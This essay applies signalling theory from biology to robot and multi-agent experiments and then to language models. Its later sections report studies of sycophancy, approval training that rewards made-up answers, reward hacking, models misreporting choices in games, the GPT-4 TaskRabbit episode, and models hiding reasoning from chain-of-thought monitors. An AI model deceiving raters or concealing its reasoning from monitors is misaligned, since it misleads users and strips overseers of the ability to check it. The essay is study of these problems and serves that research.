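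When both agents learn at once, each changes the task that the other faces. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) therefore compares joint training to coevolution. Joint training also faces the obstacle, described in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, that a signal and a response may each be useless without the other.

### Food, poison and blue lights

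The best-known robot experiments used artificial selection, and the robots learned nothing during their lives. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. They could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

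Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. In some populations the members of a colony were genetically identical, and in others they were unrelated. Selection favoured either the best individual robots or the best colonies. The researchers ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations and compared them with populations of robots whose lights they had disabled.

Colonies scored higher with working lights in three of the four combinations. Where robots were identical and selection favoured the best colonies, 12 populations evolved to light up mainly near food and to approach blue light. The other 8 lit up mainly near poison, and in 7 of these the robots avoided blue light. These lights were signals because selection had shaped the lighting and the response to fit each other.

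Signalling food worked better than signalling poison, with an average score of 260 against 197, probably because robots could keep their lights on while they fed. Yet none of the 8 populations that signalled poison switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. Changing only the lighting or only the response would have ruined the existing system. The robots that relied on timing never switched to amplitude for a similar reason. In the other two combinations where lights helped, robots that signalled poison lit up only 18% or 24% of the time when they detected it, compared with 82% in these 8 populations. Four of the populations in those two combinations did switch to signalling food, presumably because switching disrupted less.

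The exception was unrelated robots selected on individual performance. They lit up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 populations other robots still approached the light. These colonies did worse than colonies with their lights disabled. Floreano and colleagues suspected that the attraction to light had evolved earlier, when robots lit up at random. Because robots gather at food, even random lights would have been brightest there.

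Two years later, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this history more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first forced unrelated robots to light up at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was always brighter near the food than elsewhere, and robots soon evolved to approach it. The light was a cue because selection had not shaped when the robots produced it.

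The researchers then let the lighting evolve. They measured information with an index that is 0 when the light's direction is unrelated to the food's and 1 when the relation is perfectly predictable. The index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply until generation 46 as robots evolved to light up less near food. Attraction to blue light, measured on a scale where 0 means indifference, also fell. It averaged 0.06 from generation 36 on, compared with about 0.2 when lighting was random.

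The robots' lights never stopped giving away information about where the food was, although robots could have switched them off without penalty. As the lights became less informative, other robots responded to them less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food. Selection against lighting up near food therefore weakened before it had removed the behaviour. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Responses to the lights also varied, and about a third of robots avoided blue light.

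Mutation helped maintain this variation. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth, robots lit up a third less often near food. But the lights still provided about as much information, because more robots found the food and their occasional lights added up.

This is another explanation for how a harmful cue can last. Unlike a mammal breathing out carbon dioxide, these robots could easily have hidden the cue, but the advantage of hiding it shrank the more they hid it.

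Floreano and colleagues call the lights that robots emit far from food deceptive signals. But if their account of the lights' origin is right, the lights began as coercion, because they exploited a response to a cue rather than to an existing signal. The lower colony scores also don't show that a robot would have done better to ignore the lights, because following a weak clue can help one robot beat its neighbours even if all of them would be better off without lights.

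### Drawings that trigger a trained response

In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) designed a more recent model to begin with coercion, on the hypothesis that communication began as manipulation. For example, if animals flee from screeches because predators screech, a rival can screech to scare them away and take their food.

In the model, five agents first learn alone. Each sees images of handwritten digits and earns reward for choosing the action that matches the digit. The agents then see one another's drawings, which consist of two curves. They process drawings and real digits with the same network and can't tell them apart by source. The first successful drawings are sensory traps because they trigger responses that the receivers learned from digits.

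The outcome depended on the rewards. In one version, senders gained by tricking receivers, and receivers lost by responding to the drawings. Receivers became harder to fool, and the drawings became more convincing copies of digits. Receivers couldn't stop responding altogether because they still earned reward from real digits, just as small fish still need to bite at real worms.

When both sides gained from communication, the drawings soon turned into abstract marks that no longer looked like digits. Receivers must have learned to respond to these marks by training on the drawings, so the marks had become signals. Shared rewards alone may not have caused this change, because the researchers also made real digits rarer, which reduced the pressure on drawings to resemble them.

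A sender can exploit a receiver's response only if it can produce something that triggers that response. When Spiegel and colleagues replaced the digits with photographs of things such as palm trees and dolphins, simple drawings could rarely pass for the photographs. Agents that learned only from reward struggled for hundreds of rounds of training. Other agents could tell drawings from photographs and worked out which object a drawing most resembled, allowing for how hard each object was to draw. These agents could communicate about roughly half the objects almost immediately.

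### The Sir Philip Sidney game with learning agents

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used reinforcement learning to study the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can beg and a parent decides whether to feed it. In their version, weak begging reduces the child's chance of survival by a quarter and strong begging by three-quarters. A needy child dies without food. Each agent's reward is its own chance of survival plus *k* times the other's, where *k* is their relatedness.

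Both agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how good each action *a* is in each state *s*. The state here is what the two agents did in the previous round. After each action, the agent updates its estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is the reward the agent has just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state, *s*′. The learning rate, *α*, sets how much of the old estimate the new result replaces, and the discount rate, *γ*, sets how much future rewards count. The agents did best with *α* at 0.9 and *γ* at 0.1, so each new result replaced 90% of the old estimate.

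Every estimate began at zero. Each pair played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50 and then exploring less and less. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of payoffs.

They predicted that children would learn to stay silent, because for any given response from the parent, begging never raises a child's fitness and usually lowers it. Parents should then feed a silent child if *k* times the child's expected loss without food is greater than the parent's loss from giving food. The next table shows how often the agents learned the predicted strategies.

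| *k* | Healthy child's loss without food | Parent's loss from feeding | Predicted parent | Children that learned silence | Parents that learned the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Never feeds | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Always feeds | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Always feeds | 82.4% | 48.2% |

Silence, rather than honest begging, was the children's most common strategy in every case. Maynard Smith overlooked the equilibrium in which parents feed silent children.

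But the agents often failed to learn the predicted strategies. In the second case, a child whose parent always fed it would have gained 0.25 per round by staying silent instead of begging weakly, but fewer than half of the children learned to do so. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the estimates were too close together and the exploration too short. The high learning rate may also have contributed, since one unlucky round could almost erase what a child had learned about silence.

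In the third case, 38.5% of parents alternated between feeding and keeping the food. With a healthy child, the parent gets 1.85 from feeding and 1.675 from keeping, a gap of 0.175, compared with 0.62 in the second case. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that the results held for needy children too, which is harder to explain because the gap with a needy child would be 0.85 in the third case, larger than the 0.70 in the second.

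They conclude that the game gives agents no incentive to signal honestly, but their experiment could hardly have produced honest signalling. Each child was either needy in every round or healthy in every round, so begging could not reveal a change in its need. The parent is also supposed to see the child beg before deciding, but the state in its learning rule includes only the previous round's actions.

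The payoffs also rule out an honest equilibrium, which requires that the parent does better by feeding needy children but not healthy ones. In the first case, the parent gains 0.5 from saving a needy child but loses 0.8 by feeding it, so it does better by feeding no child. In the other two cases, the parent gains more than it loses by feeding even a healthy child. The experiment therefore gives evidence about which outcome learners reach when honest signalling can't be an equilibrium. A fair test of honest signalling would vary the child's need between rounds, let the parent respond to the current signal, and use payoffs that allow an honest equilibrium.

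### A learning sender with a bias

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) does vary what the sender knows. It adapts Crawford and Sobel's model, the one in which a chick always wants more food than its parent wants to give. The sender is a Q-learning algorithm, such as one a rental platform might use to suggest prices to hosts. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and always makes its best response. Messages are cheap talk, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates into reinforcement learning as a costless channel. That paper also matches a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, with a channel that agents ignore.

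If the sender and receiver want the same thing, babbling doesn't last. As with the hawk-and-marten birds, a small chance difference in how the sender uses its messages changes the receiver's responses, and those responses reward the sender for making the difference larger.

In 1,000 simulations with 21 possible states, senders that began by babbling always reached at least 98% of the benefit of full information. None reached 100%, and even senders that began by revealing everything ended up revealing slightly less. Because the sender occasionally experiments with a random message, the receiver doesn't fully trust any message and chooses an action closer to the average. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating, and the messages for the most extreme states merge.

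Calvano and colleagues prove that no pattern of messages is stable when the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all states above a threshold and nearly one message per state below it. The meanings of those lower messages kept changing because, in each state, the sender gained by using the message for the state above. The receiver then adjusted its interpretation, and the sender moved up a message again.

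Even so, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. In the cycles that Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found among opponents, each side gained at the other's expense, whereas here sender and receiver still agree that higher states call for higher actions. The result depends on the receiver keeping up with the changing meanings. Calvano and colleagues also considered receivers that have to learn, but only ones that learn faster than the sender.

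### Reading a teammate's position

Agents can influence each other without any channel for messages. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers to catch one evader. The pursuers earned 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for each time step without one. At first they were faster than the evader, but the researchers gradually slowed them until they had to work together.

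Pursuers trained with their teammates in view could still catch the evader when they moved at half its speed. Those trained without seeing their teammates failed once their speed fell to 80% of the evader's. They had learned fixed roles, such as always approaching from one side, and couldn't adjust when a teammate moved.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. It reached 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies they tested. This measure can be misleading, since two pursuers may move in related ways only because both are following the evader. It rose slightly at low speeds even for pursuers that ignored their teammates.

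Grupen and colleagues call information from an agent's position an "implicit signal". By the definitions used here, it is a cue if teammates learned to use it but training reinforced the pursuer's movements only for closing in on the evader. It is a signal if training also reinforced those movements because of how teammates reacted to them. It could be a signal, since all three pursuers gain from a capture, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Another experiment could do so by training a pursuer beside teammates that can't see it and checking whether it still learns to move the same way.

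Cazenille and colleagues instead say that agents produce signals intentionally and cues unintentionally. In their diagram of a robot swarm, signals arrive through dedicated channels, while cues come from the physical world. Intention is hard to establish in a small neural network. The type of channel is easy to check, but relying on it can misclassify behaviour. Mitri and colleagues' robots had a light for communicating, but when they lit up at random, the light was only a cue. A pursuer's position could be a signal even though it has no dedicated channel. In both cases, training history is a better guide to whether something is a signal or a cue.

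### Whether anyone uses the message

Even when agents have a dedicated channel, informative messages may have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change another agent's behaviour.

Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and the payoffs changed every round. Both agents could see the payoffs and exchange messages before acting. The messages seemed to announce the sender's next action. When each agent had two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action was 0.202.

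The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Mutual information was almost the same, at 0.198, although the messages could no longer have any effect. It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions. The original agents had used the same internal layers for both, so sorting situations by the best action also sorted the messages as a side effect.

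To test whether receivers listened, Lowe and colleagues changed the message in a given game and measured how much the receiver's choice of action changed. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The receivers had little reason to listen, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs as from the message.

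Switching off the channel in trained agents is a poor test of whether their messages were useful, because a neural network's performance may drop on any unfamiliar input. The same problem could affect the test in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), which compares a receiver's action after a message with its action after an empty one. Floreano and colleagues avoided this problem by evolving separate populations without lights, and Lowe and colleagues did so by substituting messages already familiar to the receiver.

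Messages can also influence a receiver's actions without being correlated with them. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other chooses its best reply. If the payoffs change at random between games, the best reply to "left" will be left in half the games and right in the other half. Averaged over many games, the message and the reply look unrelated, even though the receiver uses every message. Changing the message while keeping the payoffs the same reveals its influence.

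The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats high causal influence as enough to establish listening, "and thus communication". But cues and anglerfish lures also influence their receivers. Testing a trained receiver shows whether it responds, but not what shaped the response or the message. To test whether the message was shaped by its effect on the receiver, researchers can train new agents with scrambled messages, since any pattern that still appears can't have arisen from that effect. To test whether the receiver's response depends on having learned with the sender, they can train it without the sender and see whether it still responds to the message, as the agents trained only on digits did when they first saw a convincing drawing.

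## Applying the categories to language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, and nobody has to read its predictions for this to work. Later training rewards it for giving answers that people like or for solving problems. The two questions behind the table of signals, cues and coercion can therefore have different answers for different parts of a model's output, and for different readers of the same words. A single reply might affect a person paid to rate it, a program trained to imitate that person's ratings, a monitor checking for misbehaviour and the user who asked the question.

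### Answers trained on approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. People judge a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a mistake in designing the training could reward a model for manipulating people into giving it better feedback.

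This training strengthens ways of answering because of their effect on raters, so the answers meet the first condition for a signal. They don't meet the second at first, because raters respond in ways they have already acquired from other people. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), describes two such responses that a model can use: people respond well to confidence, and they find fluent, precise writing credible. By the definitions used here, approval training therefore begins as sensory exploitation.

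Much of this may not harm raters. A correct and clear explanation also wins approval, and it benefits the reader, just as a female fiddler crab may be safer under a male's hood.

The content of an answer is harder to classify. Raters believe sentences largely because people use them to tell each other things, which is a working signalling system. A false sentence from a model copies an honest one and gets the same response, so it is a false signal, like the predatory firefly's flash. An answer's length or neat layout is closer to the sundew's yellow leaves, since readers may favour it without taking it to mean anything.

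Models trained on approval can become sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of deception and mention versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that gave overly accommodating replies. A draft paper by Thormann, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, suggests a simpler explanation for some cases. Contradicting users leads to bad ratings, so a model may learn to agree without aiming to influence anyone's beliefs, much as an opossum plays dead when frightened. Thormann adds that a model trained to please might even come to represent every user's idea as brilliant, and so share the user's mistake.

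Training a language model on raters' approval can favour false answers. Suppose a model can't answer 30 questions correctly, and can respond to each with either "I don't know" or a made-up answer. Raters approve of 20% of the "I don't know" responses and 60% of the made-up answers, because they often can't tell that a made-up answer is false. The model would get 6 approvals for responding "I don't know" to all 30 questions and 18 for making up answers, so training favours making up answers.

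If raters check a share *c* of the answers and reject every invention they find, they approve an invention with probability 0.6(1 − *c*). This is less than 0.2 only if they check more than two-thirds of the answers. They could get the same result with less checking by approving more admissions.

Readers may still benefit from trusting the model that invents answers. If acting on a correct answer gains a reader 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 1 unit, acting on all 100 answers gains 70 − 30 = 40 units. The reader would gain 70 units from an honest model and 0 from ignoring the answers. Like alarm calls that are occasionally false, the model's answers are honest on average.

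The classification can change when raters adapt. Suppose they find out which answers were wrong, learn how the model sounds when it makes things up, and stop approving answers that sound that way. Their response now exists partly because of the model's own output and because it serves them better. If the model then gains approval by sounding unsure only when it is likely to be wrong, its tone has become a signal. Splitfins' tail bands seem to have become a signal in a similar way.

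Raters can adapt in this way only if they discover that an answer was false, and the user who later relies on it may have no way of telling them. Updating the reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it learns which answers raters approve of, and those may be false. If developers stop updating it, the language model can keep finding answers that the reward model overrates, like a robot that learns to attract another robot whose network no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest having one person talk to the language model and another judge its behaviour, since a person the model has manipulated is a poor judge of it.

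Adaptation can also lead to better deception, as it did with the agents whose drawings passed for digits. Similarly, raters who learn to reject obvious fabrications may end up training a model to produce ones that are harder to spot.

A model that flatters its users may have learned to do so because raters approved, but it could also have copied the flattery from human writing. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on real ratings and one on the same ratings shuffled at random between answers. Any flattery that appeared equally in both copies would not have come from its effect on raters. Scrambling the messages between two agents that are learning together uses the same idea.

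### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use this text to check what a model is doing. Typically, one AI agent reviews another's reasoning and actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text they produce. A transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory.

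Reinforcement learning on problems often rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning. Useful notes in the reasoning survive this training because they help the model's later steps reach a good answer. The text therefore works somewhat like a signal from earlier steps to later ones, although it is doubtful whether parts of a single model count as sender and receiver, just as it was for salivary glands and a stomach. Like a frog's call to a listening bat, the text is a cue to a monitor that has learned what it tends to indicate, because training didn't shape it for any effect on the monitor.

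This cue has been useful. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write down their reasoning and models that only tend to. A model that needs written reasoning to solve a problem can't simply stop producing it, any more than a mammal can stop breathing out carbon dioxide. If writing it down is only a habit, training could remove the habit without making the model worse at the task. Even necessary written reasoning may be of limited use to a monitor. A model could come to use words with private meanings, although learning from human writing makes this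 less likely. It could also write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

The text may belong to a different class if training rewards how it looks:

| What training rewards | Text shaped for its effect on the monitor? | Monitor's response shaped to this text? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | No | Yes | Cue |
| Short reasoning | No | Yes | Cue, but probably a poorer one |
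| Reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor that no longer learns | Yes | No | Coercion |
| Reasoning that helps a monitor that is also learning, where both gain | Yes | Yes | Signal |

In the third row, the monitor learned its response from earlier text that was only a cue. The new text is therefore coercion, like the anglerfish's lure, and not a false signal.

Developers can cause this change without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a network often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to score well with a reward model may also affect the reasoning. If raters see the reasoning, it may influence their judgements of the answers, and a reward model can learn those judgements without reading the reasoning. Developers might also use a monitor to find flaws in a training task, fix them and train again. Over many rounds, this could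 favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws. Showing users the reasoning might also put pressure on developers to make it look safe.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* provides some evidence that models conceal more in text written for readers. It compares models' reasoning before they answer with reasoning written in the answer itself. Models that were aware of a monitor hid misbehaviour better in the answer than in the earlier reasoning. This fits the table, since training shapes answers for their effect on readers. However, the two kinds of text also differed in style and structure, and the study didn't vary how the models were trained.

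Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that had high mutual information with their own output. They trained without a monitor so that the models couldn't learn to fool one. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

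The reasoning of these models is hard to classify. Training shaped it to be informative, but not for its effect on a receiver, since no receiver took part, so within that training it is still a cue. If developers also keep the models whose reasoning monitors understand best and discard the others, they are selecting the text for its effect on monitors, which would make it a signal. High mutual information doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the text. A model could in principle write in a private code that predicts its output perfectly but is useless to everyone else.

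Recent findings suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable cue. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though the institute gave no figures for how common this is in ordinary use.

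In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse at it with more training after the first stage. Whether training increases or reduces this control may therefore depend on the kind of training.

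Both abilities make it easier for a model to hide its reasoning without doing worse at its task, which removes the main thing that kept the cue reliable. A reason to hide it would have to come from something else, such as training that rewards reasoning for looking harmless.

### Definitions borrowed from biology

It is unclear whether language models have beliefs or intentions, just as it is with animals. Many researchers who study deception by these models have therefore borrowed the biologists' solution and define deception by its effects.

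Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition of deception from Searcy and Nowicki. In their version, deception occurs when a receiver registers something, *Y*, from a sender and responds in a way that benefits the sender. The response would be appropriate if *Y* meant that *X* was true, but *X* is false. Examples include a monkey that flees from a false alarm and a person who buys a useless medicine because a chatbot recommended it.

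The definition of deception adapted for language models makes one change to Searcy and Nowicki's. It also counts withholding a signal. Searcy and Nowicki excluded this because biologists mostly study signals in situations such as fights and courtship, where they don't expect the animals to cooperate. People expect a model to cooperate with them, so its silence can mislead them. Under this definition, even the shared whistle in Skyrms's mating game might count as deception.

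Kenton and colleagues say a response benefits a model if it improves the model's score on its training objective. They class a false statement that brings no such benefit as an error. They saw this as an advantage over biology, since developers choose the objective and can measure it, whereas an animal's fitness is hard to measure.

Chen and colleagues also require that the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, and that it is reasonable given what the receiver believes. Their third condition is that the receiver's belief differs from the sender's. Applying this condition requires knowing what the model believes, which fits poorly with their aim of avoiding claims about a model's mind. Elsewhere in the survey, they refer more simply to false beliefs.

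They also propose three tests for separating deception from error:

- The model gives the signal more often when doing so is more useful to it.
- The signal recurs in similar situations and becomes stronger over time.
- Changing the signal changes what the receiver believes and does, and so how much the sender benefits.

For example, a model might invent a reference because it doesn't know a real one. This is an error, even if the reference impresses the user. It would be deception if the model consistently invented references in situations where they won people's trust. The first two tests are good evidence that training shaped the behaviour for its effect. The third is weaker evidence by itself, because a mistake can also influence people.

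### Misreporting a choice

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models mislead others without being told to. They had 18 models play simple two-player games in which each player chose A or B. The model usually chose first, then sent the other player a cheap-talk message in its own words, and the other player chose last.

The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model can gain by announcing the option it didn't choose, provided the other player believes it. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with four variations in which misreporting was less useful or the model had a reason not to do it:

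| Variation | Models that misreported significantly more in the main game |
|---|---|
| Nobody can win any points | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| The model reads a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |
| Both players do best by making the same choice (Stag Hunt) | 4 of 18 |

Each model played every version 144 times, giving 12,960 trials. A person and another language model each recorded which choice every message announced, and the person couldn't see which version a message came from. A second person judged the 846 messages on which these two disagreed.

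Every model misreported its choice in at least some versions. The same 11 models make up the first two rows of the table, so they responded both to the points at stake and to whether the message could still make a difference. The evidence about points is weaker than the count of 11 suggests, because only four models showed the effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

The small difference between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt may have a strategic explanation. In Stag Hunt, A gives the highest reward if both players choose it, but B is safe. Models announced A and chose B 244 times, but announced B and chose A only 66 times. A model that announces A and chooses B avoids any risk while encouraging the other player to take one. Taylor and Bergen also consider a non-strategic explanation, that models handled the numbers badly and that the rewards in Stag Hunt resembled those in Matching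 Pennies.

Models that scored higher on a causal reasoning test tended to increase their misreporting more when points were at stake (a correlation of 0.57 across 17 models). Two models also misreported more in versions with extra reasoning training than in their ordinary versions. The models differed in other ways too, so neither result shows that better reasoning causes deception. The rates may not apply to current models, because the 18 models included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones.

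Signalling theory gives some reason for caution about calling this deception. In Matching Pennies, the players' interests are opposed, and a receiver that knows how the sender behaves can protect itself by ignoring cheap talk. The highest rate of misreporting was about 50%, and a model that misreports half of its choices gives the other player no information about them if it makes both choices equally often.

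Taylor and Bergen avoid this problem by asking whether a message would benefit the model if a trusting receiver acted on it. They measured what models wrote, not how other players responded, so their results cover only attempts to mislead. Such an attempt can succeed only because people who read "I chose B" usually have reason to believe it. The model uses a signalling system that honest speakers maintain, as it does when it gives false answers to raters.

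### What benefits a model

All these definitions require a benefit to the sender, or at least a possible one, but it is hard to define what benefits a model. Kenton and colleagues suggest using its score on the training objective, or an objective inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Taylor and Bergen use the goal in the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues mention positive evaluations and continued use.

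One of these benefits can occur without the others. A model that flatters a user after training gains no reward, because nothing is updating it any more. In the games, a model that won points for a false message presumably gained nothing outside the game. Continued use of a model benefits its developer, but affects the model's behaviour only if it influences later training or the choice of which model to keep.

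The selected-effect account of function can avoid this problem because it defines a behaviour's function by its history. An opossum that plays dead in front of a harmless researcher gains nothing, but the behaviour still has the function of deceiving predators because selection kept it for that effect. A model's flattery can likewise have the function of winning approval long after the last rating in training. The points in Taylor and Bergen's games are a benefit in a looser sense. Earlier training may have rewarded the models for achieving whatever goal their instructions set, and the game then gave them a goal that misreporting could help achieve.

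This reply works only when the model's training history is known. An outsider testing a finished model may not know what its developers rewarded, and even the developers may not know which rewards produced a particular behaviour.

### Deception and honest mistakes

A harder objection is that behaviour alone may not distinguish deception from error. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that deception requires at least the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. Systems that meet this condition can differ in five ways: how skilful they are, how much they learn, how inclined they are to deceive, how explicit their deception is and how aware they are of their situation.

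Thormann gives an example that seems to meet Dung's minimal condition without being strategic deception. No seahorse emoji exists, but people on several internet forums discuss one as if it did. A model trained on these discussions represents the emoji as real, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, it answers that the emoji exists and links to a forum as support. If the model has the goal of satisfying users, and convincing them with sources serves that goal, it has produced a false belief that helps it achieve its goal. Yet its answer matched its information, so Thormann considers this closer to a mistake.

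Thormann proposes separating the two by looking inside the system for simplified versions of belief and desire. These states combine flexibly to guide behaviour, and they exist because doing so was useful in the past. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited way, since it responds differently to different combinations of measured and target temperature. A system strategically deceives someone about a claim if it represents the claim as false, aims to make them believe it, and acts because it represents its behaviour as a way to achieve this. The model in the emoji example doesn't meet the first condition. A model that automatically flatters everyone has no such aim, so it doesn't strategically deceive anyone either.

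This definition is useful for identifying deception that adapts to its target, which Thormann argues is more dangerous. But it would exclude much of what biologists call deception, such as an opossum always playing dead when it sees a predator. Applying it also requires finding these states inside a network, and researchers disagree about whether the patterns they have found amount to beliefs. Thormann grants that Dung wasn't trying to define strategic deception. Thormann also quotes Tarsney, another philosopher, who responds to demands for inner states by arguing that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

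A third option, based on the functional account that Artiga and Paternotte defend, is to ask whether the behaviour exists because it misleads people. In the emoji example, training might reward the model for citing sources because sources convince users. But citing a source would have been just as convincing if the emoji had existed. The falsehood came from the forums and did not contribute to the reward, so the model's answer is an error rather than deception.

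The model that made up answers to 30 questions is different because raters mistook its inventions for correct answers and approved of them, which made inventions more common during training. The inventions therefore have the function of misleading raters, whether or not the model represents them as false. This distinction depends on the model's training history and does not require the model to have beliefs. The experiment with shuffled ratings could help to separate the two cases. False answers learned from forums should appear in both copies of the model, while those that training favoured because they fooled raters should be more common in the copy trained on real ratings.

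### The lesson from ape language

People easily read too much into another creature's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language with research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers don't want.

Early researchers who taught apes sign language relied on striking anecdotes, and some of them had raised the animals like children. Over several years a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs from American Sign Language, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who began as an enthusiast, recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted what happened in them, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Clever Hans, a horse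 that seemed to do arithmetic, had likewise been responding to its trainer's breathing.

Nim and Hans were reading cues, since their trainers gave them information unintentionally. Nim's own signs are also easy to misclassify. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, he repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suggested that apes had simply learned that making a lot of signs brought food or tickles sooner. If so, reward shaped the signs for their effect on trainers, who responded as they would to a person's signs. A language model can learn in much the same way to produce whatever raters approve of.

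Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. GPT-4 famously claimed to have impaired vision so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a test designed to block bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which could have just been bad ones. In other studies, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and then treated harmful methods as evidence of scheming, when the models may only have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out that models can scheme, and they ask for stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

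Taylor and Bergen answer some of this criticism in their experiment. They registered their predictions in advance, hid the conditions from the person judging the messages, and included versions of the game in which misreporting was pointless. The version where the other player has already chosen is the most useful, because the payoffs stay the same but the message can no longer affect the choice. If the misreports were random mistakes, they should be as common there as in the main game, but 11 models misreported less.

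This makes random error an unlikely explanation for those models, but the experiment can't show where their sensitivity to the situation came from. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded misleading messages in other competitive tasks. The models may also have learned it from human writing, in which people bluff when bluffing might work and have little reason to once the other side has moved. Observers who avoid attributing intentions to a model can still be too quick to attribute a function to its behaviour. Scarantino makes the same complaint about biologists who assume that a signal is an adaptation.
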